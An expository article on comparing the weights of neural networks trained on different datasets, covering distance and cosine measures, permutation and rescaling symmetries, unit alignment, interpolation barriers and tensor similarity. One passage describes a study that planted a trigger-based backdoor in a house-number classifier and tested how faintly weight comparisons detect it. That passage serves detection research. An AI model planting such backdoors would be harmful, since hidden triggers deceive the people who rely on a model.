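# Comparing the weights of neural networks trained on different datasets

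## What does it mean to compare the weights of two networks?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the examples in a dataset. Two networks with the same architecture (the same parts, of the same sizes, joined in the same way) therefore end up with different weights if they train on different datasets. They still have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so researchers can subtract one network's weights from the other's and study the difference.

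Comparing weights has practical uses. An engineer who adapts a model of one turbulent flow to another may want to know which part of the model had to change. Someone who downloads a language model that a stranger has modified may want to know what the stranger taught it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the public repository Hugging Face held more than 3,000 versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025, and that developers who release a model's weights frequently keep the training data to themselves. With so many trained networks available, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats weights as a new kind of data.

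### A network small enough to write out

Take a network that receives two numbers, the brightness $x_1$ of a picture's left half and the brightness $x_2$ of its right half, and decides whether the left half is clearly the brighter one. Between input and output stand two hidden units. Each multiplies the two inputs by two weights of its own and adds the products; if the sum is negative, the unit puts out zero instead (a rule known as ReLU, for rectified linear unit). The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that picture. The network's output is the activation of unit 1 minus the activation of unit 2, and a positive output means "yes". The four weights that lead into the hidden units form a matrix with one row per unit:

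$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a picture with both halves at brightness 1, the activations are 3 and 4, the output is −1, and the answer is no.

Real networks differ from this one mainly in size, though their units usually also add a constant, called the bias. A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. A deep network has many layers, each with its own weight matrix, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

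Before training, a random number generator fills the matrices with small values, called the random initialisation. Training then goes through the dataset in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The generator starts from a number called the seed, which also determines the order of the examples and, as *Model Stock* (2024) notes, the random alterations made to images during training. One complete training with its own seed is called a run. The random initialisation can still be visible at the end of a run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a lightly trained classifier of cats and dogs in which 95.8% of the first-layer weights were still within their initial range.

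Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on one dataset, the base model, rather than from random weights, and continues training it on new data. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes this as a move from weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Here $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as $\Phi_0$, which for the language model GPT-3 means about 175 billion numbers for every new task. The paper's method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a base matrix and learns only an addition to it, $\Delta W = BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ and a short wide matrix $A$. This can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000, but $\Delta W$ can change the layer along only a few directions.

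### What makes two weights correspond

Subtracting one network's weights from another's makes sense only if weights in the same position, such as row 2, column 1 of a given weight matrix, play the same role in both networks. Whether they do depends on how the two networks were created.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is simple because corresponding entries are the same weight before and after fine-tuning. The weight difference ΔW records how much each weight changed, and the change is usually small. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, on eight language tasks. Measured by an L1 distance, which is based on the absolute differences between entries, the fine-tuned matrices were between 0.1 and 3.3 from the base model, while two random initialisations would be about 17 to 20 apart. *How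 Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar result for sixteen saved states of a chemical model, each fine-tuned on 36 tasks. The fine-tuned models stayed close to their starting states, at least in a two-dimensional projection of the last block's weights.

When two networks are fine-tuned from one base model on different datasets, each weight in one corresponds to the weight in the other that started as the same base weight. It is often more useful to measure each network from the base than directly from the other, and *Model Stock* does this by treating the base weights as the zero point of the space. A shared start removes the randomness of the starting point, as *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) points out, though different batches can still push the two networks apart.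 *Chair Segments* (2020), a study of networks that outline chairs in images, found that two networks fine-tuned from a common base ended up closer to each other than two trained from random starts.

Networks trained from independent random starts don't share such a history. In the small example, unit 1 might respond to the left half of the picture after one run, while unit 2 might do so after another. The matrices would differ even though the networks gave the same answers, because renumbering hidden units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) describes independently trained networks as lacking a shared reference frame for their units. A researcher therefore has to match the units, a step called alignment, before subtracting one network's weights from the other's.

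In *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) compared every pair among 329 image classifiers of one architecture, 53,956 pairs in all. Each layer of these convolutional networks slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input. The same kernel can appear at different positions in different networks, so they first paired the kernels that correlated most strongly.

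### The usual measures

Suppose three people fine-tune the small network on three datasets and arrive at

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entrywise difference is just the subtraction, $\Delta W = W - W_0$. For network B it is

$$\Delta W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

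which shows at a glance that the two weights on the diagonal stayed put. A matrix with millions of entries needs a summary. The most common one is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

For B this gives $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Many papers call this quantity the L2 distance between the two sets of weights. Whether a shift of 1.41 is large depends on the size of the weights, so it is often better to divide by the norm of the starting weights and report the relative displacement, $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_0\|_F$. Here $\|W_0\|_F = 5$, so network B's relative displacement is about 0.28.

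Cosine similarity leaves size out altogether. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(W_0, W) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{0,ij}\, W_{ij}}{\|W_0\|_F \, \|W\|_F}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two weight matrices point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each matrix's mean from its entries, so adding a constant to every weight does not change it.

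| Network | Frobenius norm of ΔW | Relative displacement | Cosine with $W_0$ | Correlation with $W_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

By distance, B is closest to the base model and A is furthest away. By cosine similarity the order is reversed, with A closest and B furthest, because A is $W_0$ multiplied by 1.5 and so points in the same direction. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found the same disagreement in BERT, where the deeper blocks of layers had moved further from the base model than the shallow ones by L1 distance but less far by angle. (Larger starting weights in the deeper blocks would be enough to produce this.) A claim that one part of a network "changed most" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

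The choice of zero point matters as much. The cosine between $W_A$ and $W_B$ is 0.96, but nearly all of that agreement comes from the base model, which both networks contain. The cosine between their differences from the base model, $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_B$, is exactly 0, so the 0.96 is not evidence that training on the two datasets had similar effects.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

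Network B's weights moved least, but it is the only one of the three networks that gives different answers from the base model. For the picture with both halves at brightness 1, its activations are 4 and 3 and its output is +1, which means yes, while the base model answers no. Network A multiplies every output by 1.5, so its answers stay the same. Network C changes the activations for this picture from 3 and 4 to 5 and 6, but the output is still −1. Its output matches the base model's for every picture, because it adds equal amounts to the two units and these cancel in the subtraction.

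Two networks can differ in their weights, activations or behaviour, and these are separate findings. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* how activations and behaviour are related. If two networks give clearly different outputs for the same inputs, their activations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But networks with different activations can still give the same outputs. Braun (2025) proves a strong version of this for networks without the ReLU step. Many solutions reach the same minimal training error, and some families of them allow almost any pattern of activations in the hidden layer.

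Similarity in weights does not reliably indicate similarity in behaviour. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found a pair of classifiers whose kernels were 99% similar but whose accuracies over eight kinds of image distortion were uncorrelated. In another pair, the kernels were only 16% similar but the accuracies were almost perfectly correlated. For this reason, some studies measure weights, activations and behaviour. *FlowGenesis* (2026) compares independently trained networks by their activations on 1,000 test examples, the cosine between matched units' weights, and the classes they predict. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also considers whether two networks will behave alike in the future, and observes that most research has dealt with weights and present function.

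Given all this, why look at weights when behaviour is what people care about? The main reason is that activations and outputs exist only for inputs that somebody supplies. Network C would pass any test made of pictures, since brightness is never negative. If a later user rescales the pictures so that dark halves count as negative, the input $(1, -0.5)$ gives an output of 3 in the base model and 3.5 in network C. The tests could not have caught this, whereas the difference between the matrices was there to see all along. Zhong and Raghunathan put the point in one line of algebra. If $a$ is whatever arrives at a layer, then

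$$W_{\text{post}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W\,a$$

where $W_{\text{post}}$ is the fine-tuned matrix. ΔW thus fixes how that layer's response to *every* possible $a$ has changed, before the ReLU or any similar step, including inputs that nobody thought to try.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a particular trigger sets off. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted one in a network that reads house numbers. Late in training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelled those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. They scored each similarity measure on how sharply it separated the network's states before the backdoor from those after it. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, close to nothing. Comparing outputs on triggered images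 scored 0.62, but a tester can only do this if they already know the trigger. The plain cosine between weight matrices, which needs no images, scored 0.15.

The backdoor must be somewhere in the weights, but a simple measure of difference detects it only faintly, as in that last result, and doesn't reveal what it is. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity between raw weights may work for successive checkpoints from one training run but fail for networks that were trained differently.

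A large difference between two networks' weights may come from their datasets or from other parts of training. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) reports that weights move less during fine-tuning when the earlier dataset resembled the new one, perhaps because the two share simple visual features. This suggests that the distance depends partly on the data. In BERT, however, Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that the distance grew with the number of fine-tuning steps. The weights moved least on the task with 234 steps and most on the task with 36,816. Someone who saw only the two distances could easily mistake the effect of longer training for that of a less similar dataset. The random start, the order of the batches and the numbering of the hidden units can also make the weights differ. Every method of comparison therefore has to separate the differences due to the data from those that would have appeared whatever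 the network had trained on.

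## Why can networks with different weights compute the same function?

A network's function is the full set of its answers, one for every possible input. Many different sets of weights produce the same answers, and for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units a few lines of algebra show why. Let $u_k$ stand for the incoming weights of hidden unit $k$ and $v_k$ for its outgoing weight. For an input $x$ the output is

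$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k \cdot x)$$

Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change its output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this property, called permutation symmetry, to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

ReLU brings a second freedom, rescaling symmetry. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and so

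$$\frac{v_k}{c}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(c\,u_k \cdot x) = v_k\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k \cdot x)$$

A unit's incoming weights can grow by a factor of $c$ if its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. (A negative $c$ won't do, because the unit would then fall silent for exactly those inputs that used to activate it.)

Here are two small networks, S and T, that differ in both ways:

| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing |
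|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network S | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Network T | (0, 2) | 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 4 |
| T minus S | (−1, 2) | −0.5 | (0.5, −1) | 1 |

S and T both compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Unit 2 of T contributes the same term as unit 1 of S, with incoming weights half as large and an outgoing weight twice as large. Unit 1 of T contributes the same term as unit 2 of S, with incoming weights twice as large and an outgoing weight half as large. Yet all six weights differ between the two networks. The relative displacement over all six is 0.71, and the cosine similarity between the two incoming matrices is exactly 0, about what two unrelated networks would give.

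The units in a layer of $n$ units can be ordered in $n!$ ways, a number that grows rapidly with $n$. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{82}$.

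Splitting a ReLU unit in two can also leave the network's function unchanged. For example, two copies of a unit with the same incoming weights, and with outgoing weights of 1 and 3, are equivalent to a single unit with an outgoing weight of 4. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) include such splits in a class they call semi-permutations. One network may therefore use two units where another uses one, in which case no renumbering of the units makes the two sets of weights equal.

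### Normalised layers and transformers

Most modern networks contain normalisation steps, which keep activations within a steady range and add further symmetries. RMSNorm, common in language models, divides a layer's values by their root mean square. If all the values grow by a factor of 1.5, so does the root mean square, and the factor cancels. If such a step followed the hidden units of network A from the previous section, whose weights were the base model's times 1.5, the next layer would receive exactly the same numbers as in the base model. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, standardises each unit separately over a batch of examples. Tripling one unit's incoming weights then leaves the network's output the same, even with unchanged outgoing weights, as long as the stored averages are scaled to match.

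RMSNorm also allows rotations. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer, and every layer adds its result to this list, known as the residual stream. Rotating the list as a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it. Once the learned scale factors inside RMSNorm have been moved into the neighbouring matrices, one can therefore multiply every matrix that writes into the stream by a rotation matrix $O$, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of $O$, without changing the network's outputs. Theus and colleagues extend this to the older LayerNorm by rewriting it as RMSNorm plus a step that subtracts the mean. All the layers share one stream, so the same $O$ must be used throughout the network, but it can mix every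 coordinate with every other, so a single weight in the original network may have no single counterpart in the rotated one.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, is looser still. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. With one row of $X$ per token, a head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V W_O$$

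where $d$ is the head's width and softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$, $W_Q M$ and $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$ have the same product, because $M$ and its inverse meet in the middle. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ have the same freedom. In a head of width 64, $M$ has 4,096 entries to choose. The heads' results add up, so their order is arbitrary too, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes out.

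Architectural details restrict which weight changes leave the function the same. Many language models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so a matrix $M$ still cancels only if it commutes with the rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that this shrinks the set of symmetries, and concludes that attention with rotary embeddings can express strictly more functions. In the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, the symmetries depend on the activation function. Many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function for which Theus and colleagues list only permutations.

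None of this usually interferes with comparing the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version, because their units still correspond, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Finding which unit corresponds to which

Networks trained from independent starts can be compared by their units' activations. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random start. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded each unit's activation over the validation images and correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. For the first layer, which has 96 kernels, this gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations. Correlation does not depend on the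 scale of the activations, so rescaling symmetry does not affect the comparison.

They then paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit of the first network with the most correlated unit of the second, even if that unit is already paired. One-to-one matching gives each unit a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. For most first-layer units, both methods chose the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Agreement was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lowest in the fourth. They were testing whether networks learn the same features, but one-to-one matching can also be used to renumber one network's units to fit another's before subtracting their weights.

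Activation matching needs inputs, and with two datasets somebody must decide which inputs to use. Weight matching, one of three methods in *Git Re-Basin*, needs none. If $\Theta_S$ and $\Theta_T$ are all the weights of two networks as long lists, it looks for the renumbering $\pi$ that brings them closest:

$$\min_\pi \|\Theta_S - \pi(\Theta_T)\|^2$$

Renumbering doesn't alter the length of $\Theta_T$, so this is the same as making the inner product $\Theta_S \cdot \pi(\Theta_T)$ as large as possible. With one hidden layer the inner product breaks up into one score per pair of units:

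$$M_{ij} = u_i^{(S)} \cdot u_j^{(T)} + v_i^{(S)} \cdot v_j^{(T)}$$

The remaining step is to pick one score from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even 64 units allow about $10^{89}$ of them, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. It first reverses the signs of the scores, so that the best combination has the smallest total. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column then lowers the total of every combination equally, so the best one stays the best. The algorithm repeats such subtractions to create zeros until it can choose exactly one zero from each row and column.

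On networks S and T, however, weight matching fails to find the correct pairing because the rescaled weights give both pairings the same score. Pairing the units by number (unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2) scores $3 + 12 = 15$, and the correct, crossed pairing also scores $8.5 + 6.5 = 15$.

The remedy is to fix the scale of each unit beforehand. Krauss, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights*, do this in a study of thirty small image classifiers. If a unit's incoming weights have norm $a$ and its outgoing weights have norm $b$, they multiply the former by $\sqrt{b/a}$ and divide the latter by it. Both norms are then $\sqrt{ab}$, whatever scale the unit had before. In the example this gives:

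| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network S, rescaled | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | (0, 1.73) | 1.73 |
| Network T, rescaled | (0, 1.73) | 1.73 | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |

Now the pairing by number scores 4.9 and the crossed pairing scores 10. After the swap, every entry of the weight difference is zero, as it should be for two networks with the same function.

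How much this affects comparisons of trained networks depends on the measure. Krauss and colleagues rescaled the units of their networks up or down by factors of up to 8, which didn't change any prediction they checked. But a measure of the gap between datasets, calculated from the raw weights, fell to about 65% of its original size.

Deep networks pose a harder problem, because renumbering one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's matrix. The best numbering for layer 3 depends on the numberings of layers 2 and 4. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast for large networks. They settle for an approximation. Starting from the original numbering, the algorithm visits the hidden layers in random order. At layer $\ell$ it holds the permutations $P$ of all the other layers fixed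 and runs the assignment step on the table of scores

$$W_\ell^{(S)} P_{\ell-1} \big(W_\ell^{(T)}\big)^\top + \big(W_{\ell+1}^{(S)}\big)^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^{(T)}$$

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both under the current numbering of the neighbouring layers. The sweeps repeat until no layer changes. No step can lower the total score, so the procedure always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but it may not find the best numbering.

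For transformers, Theus and colleagues add steps that follow from the symmetries above. They compare heads by the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$, which don't depend on $M$, and pair them using the same kind of matching. They find the best rotation $O$ by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple directions, to the weights along the residual stream. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* also matches the order of the heads first, then refines the alignment by gradient descent. In its experiments, leaving out either stage made the result worse.

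### Interpolation as a test of alignment

Suppose an algorithm has paired the units of two independently trained networks. One way to check its work is to average the weights. If two paired units both detect the left half of a picture, their average detects it too. If one detects the left half and the other the right, the average is a muddle. Researchers usually check the whole straight line between the two networks and report the loss barrier, where the loss $L$ is the error that training reduces:

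$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_S + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_T)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\Theta_S) + L(\Theta_T)\big)$$

If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Averaging the weights of the original networks S and T gives hidden units with incoming weights (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5). These point in the same direction, so the averaged network in effect has only one hidden unit. For the input $(1, -1)$ it gives 0, where S and T both give 2. If we swap T's units before averaging but don't rescale them, the averaged network computes $2.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3.375\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is 12.5% too large everywhere. If we also rescale them, it computes the same function as S and T.

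In *Git Re-Basin*, weight matching removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). A barrier remained between CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width and between ImageNet networks, though on ImageNet it was 67% lower than without matching. *Mode Combinability* (2023) points out that the original ResNet demonstrations depended on a particular type of normalisation and on networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Later work relaxed the normalisation requirement.

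Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to connect networks early in training. But *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single permutation, typically computed at the end of training, can connect two networks at every stage of their training. This suggests that a suitable permutation existed early in training but the search didn't find it. It is also good evidence that the paired neurons really correspond, since a pairing that fit the final weights by chance would be unlikely to fit earlier ones.

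The first experiments on transformers were less encouraging, because permutations alone left large barriers. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and small language models of the GPT-2 type on a collection of books, each from independent starts. Their barriers on test data were:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
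|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In the last two rows, an optimiser adjusts the alignment to lower the loss of the averaged network. It starts from the result of weight matching and hardly changed the permutations found there. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, so weight matching had already paired the heads and the feed-forward units about as well as this method could. The zeros should be read with some caution because the optimiser worked directly on the quantity that the test measures. They show that an equivalent version of the second network can be averaged with the first without raising the loss, which is slightly weaker than showing that each pair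 of units does the same job.

The barrier measured by interpolating between two networks can mislead whether it is high or low. Averaging two imperfectly correlated units gives a unit whose activations vary less than either original's, and this shrinkage builds up across layers. *Model Merging* (2026) warns that barriers can stay high for this reason even after a good alignment. A correction called REPAIR resets the activations' statistics, and *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) finds that it helps much less when merging many networks than when merging a few. Conversely, very wide networks may have no barrier even without alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) gives evidence that two such networks can respond to nearly separate sets of directions, so that their average behaves like both networks running side by side. In that case, a zero barrier doesn't show which units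 correspond.

### When the two datasets differ

The barrier formula takes for granted that there is one loss and that both networks do well on it. A network trained on digits and a network trained on clothing have no such loss in common, and somebody has to invent one. Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, use an equal mixture:

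$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_1 + L_2)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on the two datasets. Even then the endpoints are poor. A network trained on upright digits gets nearly all of them right but only about 10% of digits turned by 90°, and so about 55% of the mixture. The output units need a convention as well. To merge a digit network with a clothing network, the researchers let the digit 0 and the T-shirt share output 0, which is arbitrary.

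One experiment varied how much the datasets differed by training one network on upright digits and another on the same digits turned by a fixed angle. After weight matching, the averaged network's accuracy on the mixture of both datasets was 98.5% with no rotation, 89.7% at 45° and 70.9% at 90°.

It would be natural to read the fall as a measure of how far the networks' features had drifted apart, but that isn't quite right. Yamada and colleagues also searched for the permutation that directly minimised the mixed loss, which requires data from both sides:

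| Datasets | No alignment | Weight matching | Permutation learned from data | One network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; digits turned 90° | 56.1% | 70.9% | 93.5% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes; last five | 10.0% | 58.9% | 89.8% | 95.6% |
| Digits; clothing | 45.8% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 94.0% |

In every case, weight matching had missed a much better permutation. Among many alternative permutations for the 90° pair, those that brought the weights closer together did not give a lower loss. So when the datasets differ, the permutation that makes the weight difference smallest is not the one that makes the average work best, although Ainsworth and colleagues had found little difference between the two for a single dataset. For comparing weights, I would claim only that neither permutation is by definition the true one, and that a weight difference calculated after alignment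 should be reported with the criterion used to choose the permutation.

Krauss and colleagues avoided interpolation for this reason. Instead, they checked whether the paired units' activations correlated on a fixed set of 3,000 test images, 1,000 from each of their three datasets. The alignment had used only weights, so the check was independent of it. The check still involves choosing images, but it doesn't require a network to perform a task it never learned.

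### Units without a counterpart

An assignment algorithm pairs every unit, even one that has no real counterpart. Li and colleagues describe what can happen when one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five. Five of the pairs make sense, but the sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner. This pair would appear as a large change in a map of the weight difference, although neither unit is a changed version of the other. Networks trained on different datasets probably have more units without counterparts, since a unit that detects shoe soles has no obvious match in a network that has seen only digits.

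Alignment also makes unrelated networks look alike, because it selects the best of so many pairings. Krauss and colleagues measured dissimilarity by how often matching weights disagree in sign, counting weights more heavily when they are large in both networks. Unrelated weights should score about 0.5, since their signs agree half the time by chance. But the researchers' untrained networks scored 0.27 after alignment. A score of 0.25 for two trained networks would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned anything similar.

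The size of this effect depends on how many weights each unit has. The cosine similarity between two random lists of $n$ numbers is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a unit with 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel of a digit image, that is about 0.04, and even the best match among 64 candidates won't be very similar. For ten outgoing weights it is about 0.32, and a close match by chance is easy to find. The baseline therefore has to come from networks of the same shape, aligned by the same method. These can be untrained networks or pairs of networks trained on the same dataset from different starting weights. Comparing with the trained pairs isolates the effect of the data.

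Different methods can also pair the hidden units of the same two networks very differently. Krauss and colleagues compared weight matching from *Git Re-Basin* with their own method, which also used the Hungarian algorithm but scored the pairs differently. The two methods agreed on only 16.5% of the hidden units, although both produced better activation correlations than the original numbering did. Conclusions about groups of networks can still hold despite this much disagreement, but one alignment is not enough evidence that unit 17 in one network became unit 42 in the other.

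### Tensor similarity

For some architectures, there is a way to compare weights without pairing the units at all. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues achieve this by replacing ReLU with multiplication. In their bilinear layers, each hidden unit $h$ forms two weighted sums of the inputs, with weights $l_h$ and $r_h$, and multiplies them. With outgoing weights $v_h$, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_h v_h\,(l_h \cdot x)(r_h \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \sum_h v_h\, l_{hi}\, r_{hj}$$

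The table $A$ contains everything the layer does, and the hidden units have dropped out of it. Their order disappears in the sum over $h$, and any rescaling cancels in the product. A bilinear cousin of network S might have $l_1 = r_1 = (1, 0)$, $l_2 = r_2 = (0, 1)$ and outgoing weights 2 and 3. A cousin of T might have $l_1 = (0, 2)$, $r_1 = (0, 1)$, $l_2 = (0.5, 0)$, $r_2 = (1, 0)$ and outgoing weights 1.5 and 4. For both,

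$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Different tables can still give the same function because $x_1x_2$ equals $x_2x_1$, so only the sum of $A_{12}$ and $A_{21}$ affects the output. The method removes this ambiguity by averaging the two entries. A network with several outputs has one table for each, and together the tables form a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions. Tensor similarity, a form of cosine similarity between two such tensors, equals 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, the inner product computed from the weights also equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs from a normal distribution, so the measure covers the whole input space without running the networks on any examples. In deep networks the full tensor would be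 far too large to store, so the calculation proceeds layer by layer.

Tensor similarity scored 0.24 on the backdoored house-number reader from the previous section, where the plain cosine between weights scored 0.15. It scored 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9, the backdoor's target. In another experiment, a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then one more digit at a time up to 9. The researchers next removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. While the 9s were missing, the part of the tensor that produces the output "9" resembled the same part from before the network had ever seen a 9. The plain cosine showed this resemblance much more weakly and ambiguously.

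The measure only works on networks in which every step is a multiplication or an addition, which rules out ReLU, GELU and the softmax in ordinary attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use attention that multiplies two simpler patterns together, and they cite evidence that such models perform nearly as well as standard ones. But the measure can't be applied to the thousands of trained networks that people already want to compare.

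It is also disputed whether the comparison should cover all possible inputs. A commenter on Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' online summary objected that, in a language model, much of the measured dissimilarity would come from behaviour on random strings that nobody will ever type. One of the researchers replied that he saw this as an advantage, and that the formula could be weighted towards a chosen dataset. Including such strings is reasonable when looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but the weighted version seems better for studying what a network learned from new data. Weighting does, however, make the result depend on examples again, which the method was meant to avoid.

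All four of the paper's experiments compare stages of a single training run. The algebra also holds for networks trained from independent initializations on different datasets, but the experiments don't cover that case. To compare ordinary ReLU networks, one can either align their units and check the result against a baseline, or use summaries that don't depend on how the units are numbered, such as the covariances of their weights.

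## How is a difference map made, and what can it show?

A difference map is a picture or table of ΔW, arranged by entry, kernel or layer. Making one for a base model and its fine-tuned version only requires subtracting one model's weights from the other's. Before reading the map, it helps to know how training data affect ΔW. A short derivation shows this for the simplest kind of training.

### How the data enter the difference

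Take one layer with weight matrix $W$. It receives an input $a$ and computes $z = Wa$, before any ReLU. For each training example there is an error signal $\delta$, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each entry of $z$ rose. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ raises $z_i$ in proportion to $a_j$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, a_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, a^\top$$

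Plain gradient descent subtracts this matrix, multiplied by a small learning rate $\eta$. Adding up the steps for every example $n$ that training visited gives

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_n \delta_n\, a_n^\top$$

Each row of ΔW is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs that the layer received during fine-tuning, with the error signals as coefficients. In mathematical terms, the rows lie in the span of those inputs. For any new input $x$,

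$$\Delta W\, x = -\eta \sum_n \delta_n\, (a_n \cdot x)$$

so the layer's response to $x$ changes only as far as $x$ overlaps with something from the new data. If $x$ is at right angles to all the training inputs, the response stays exactly as it was.

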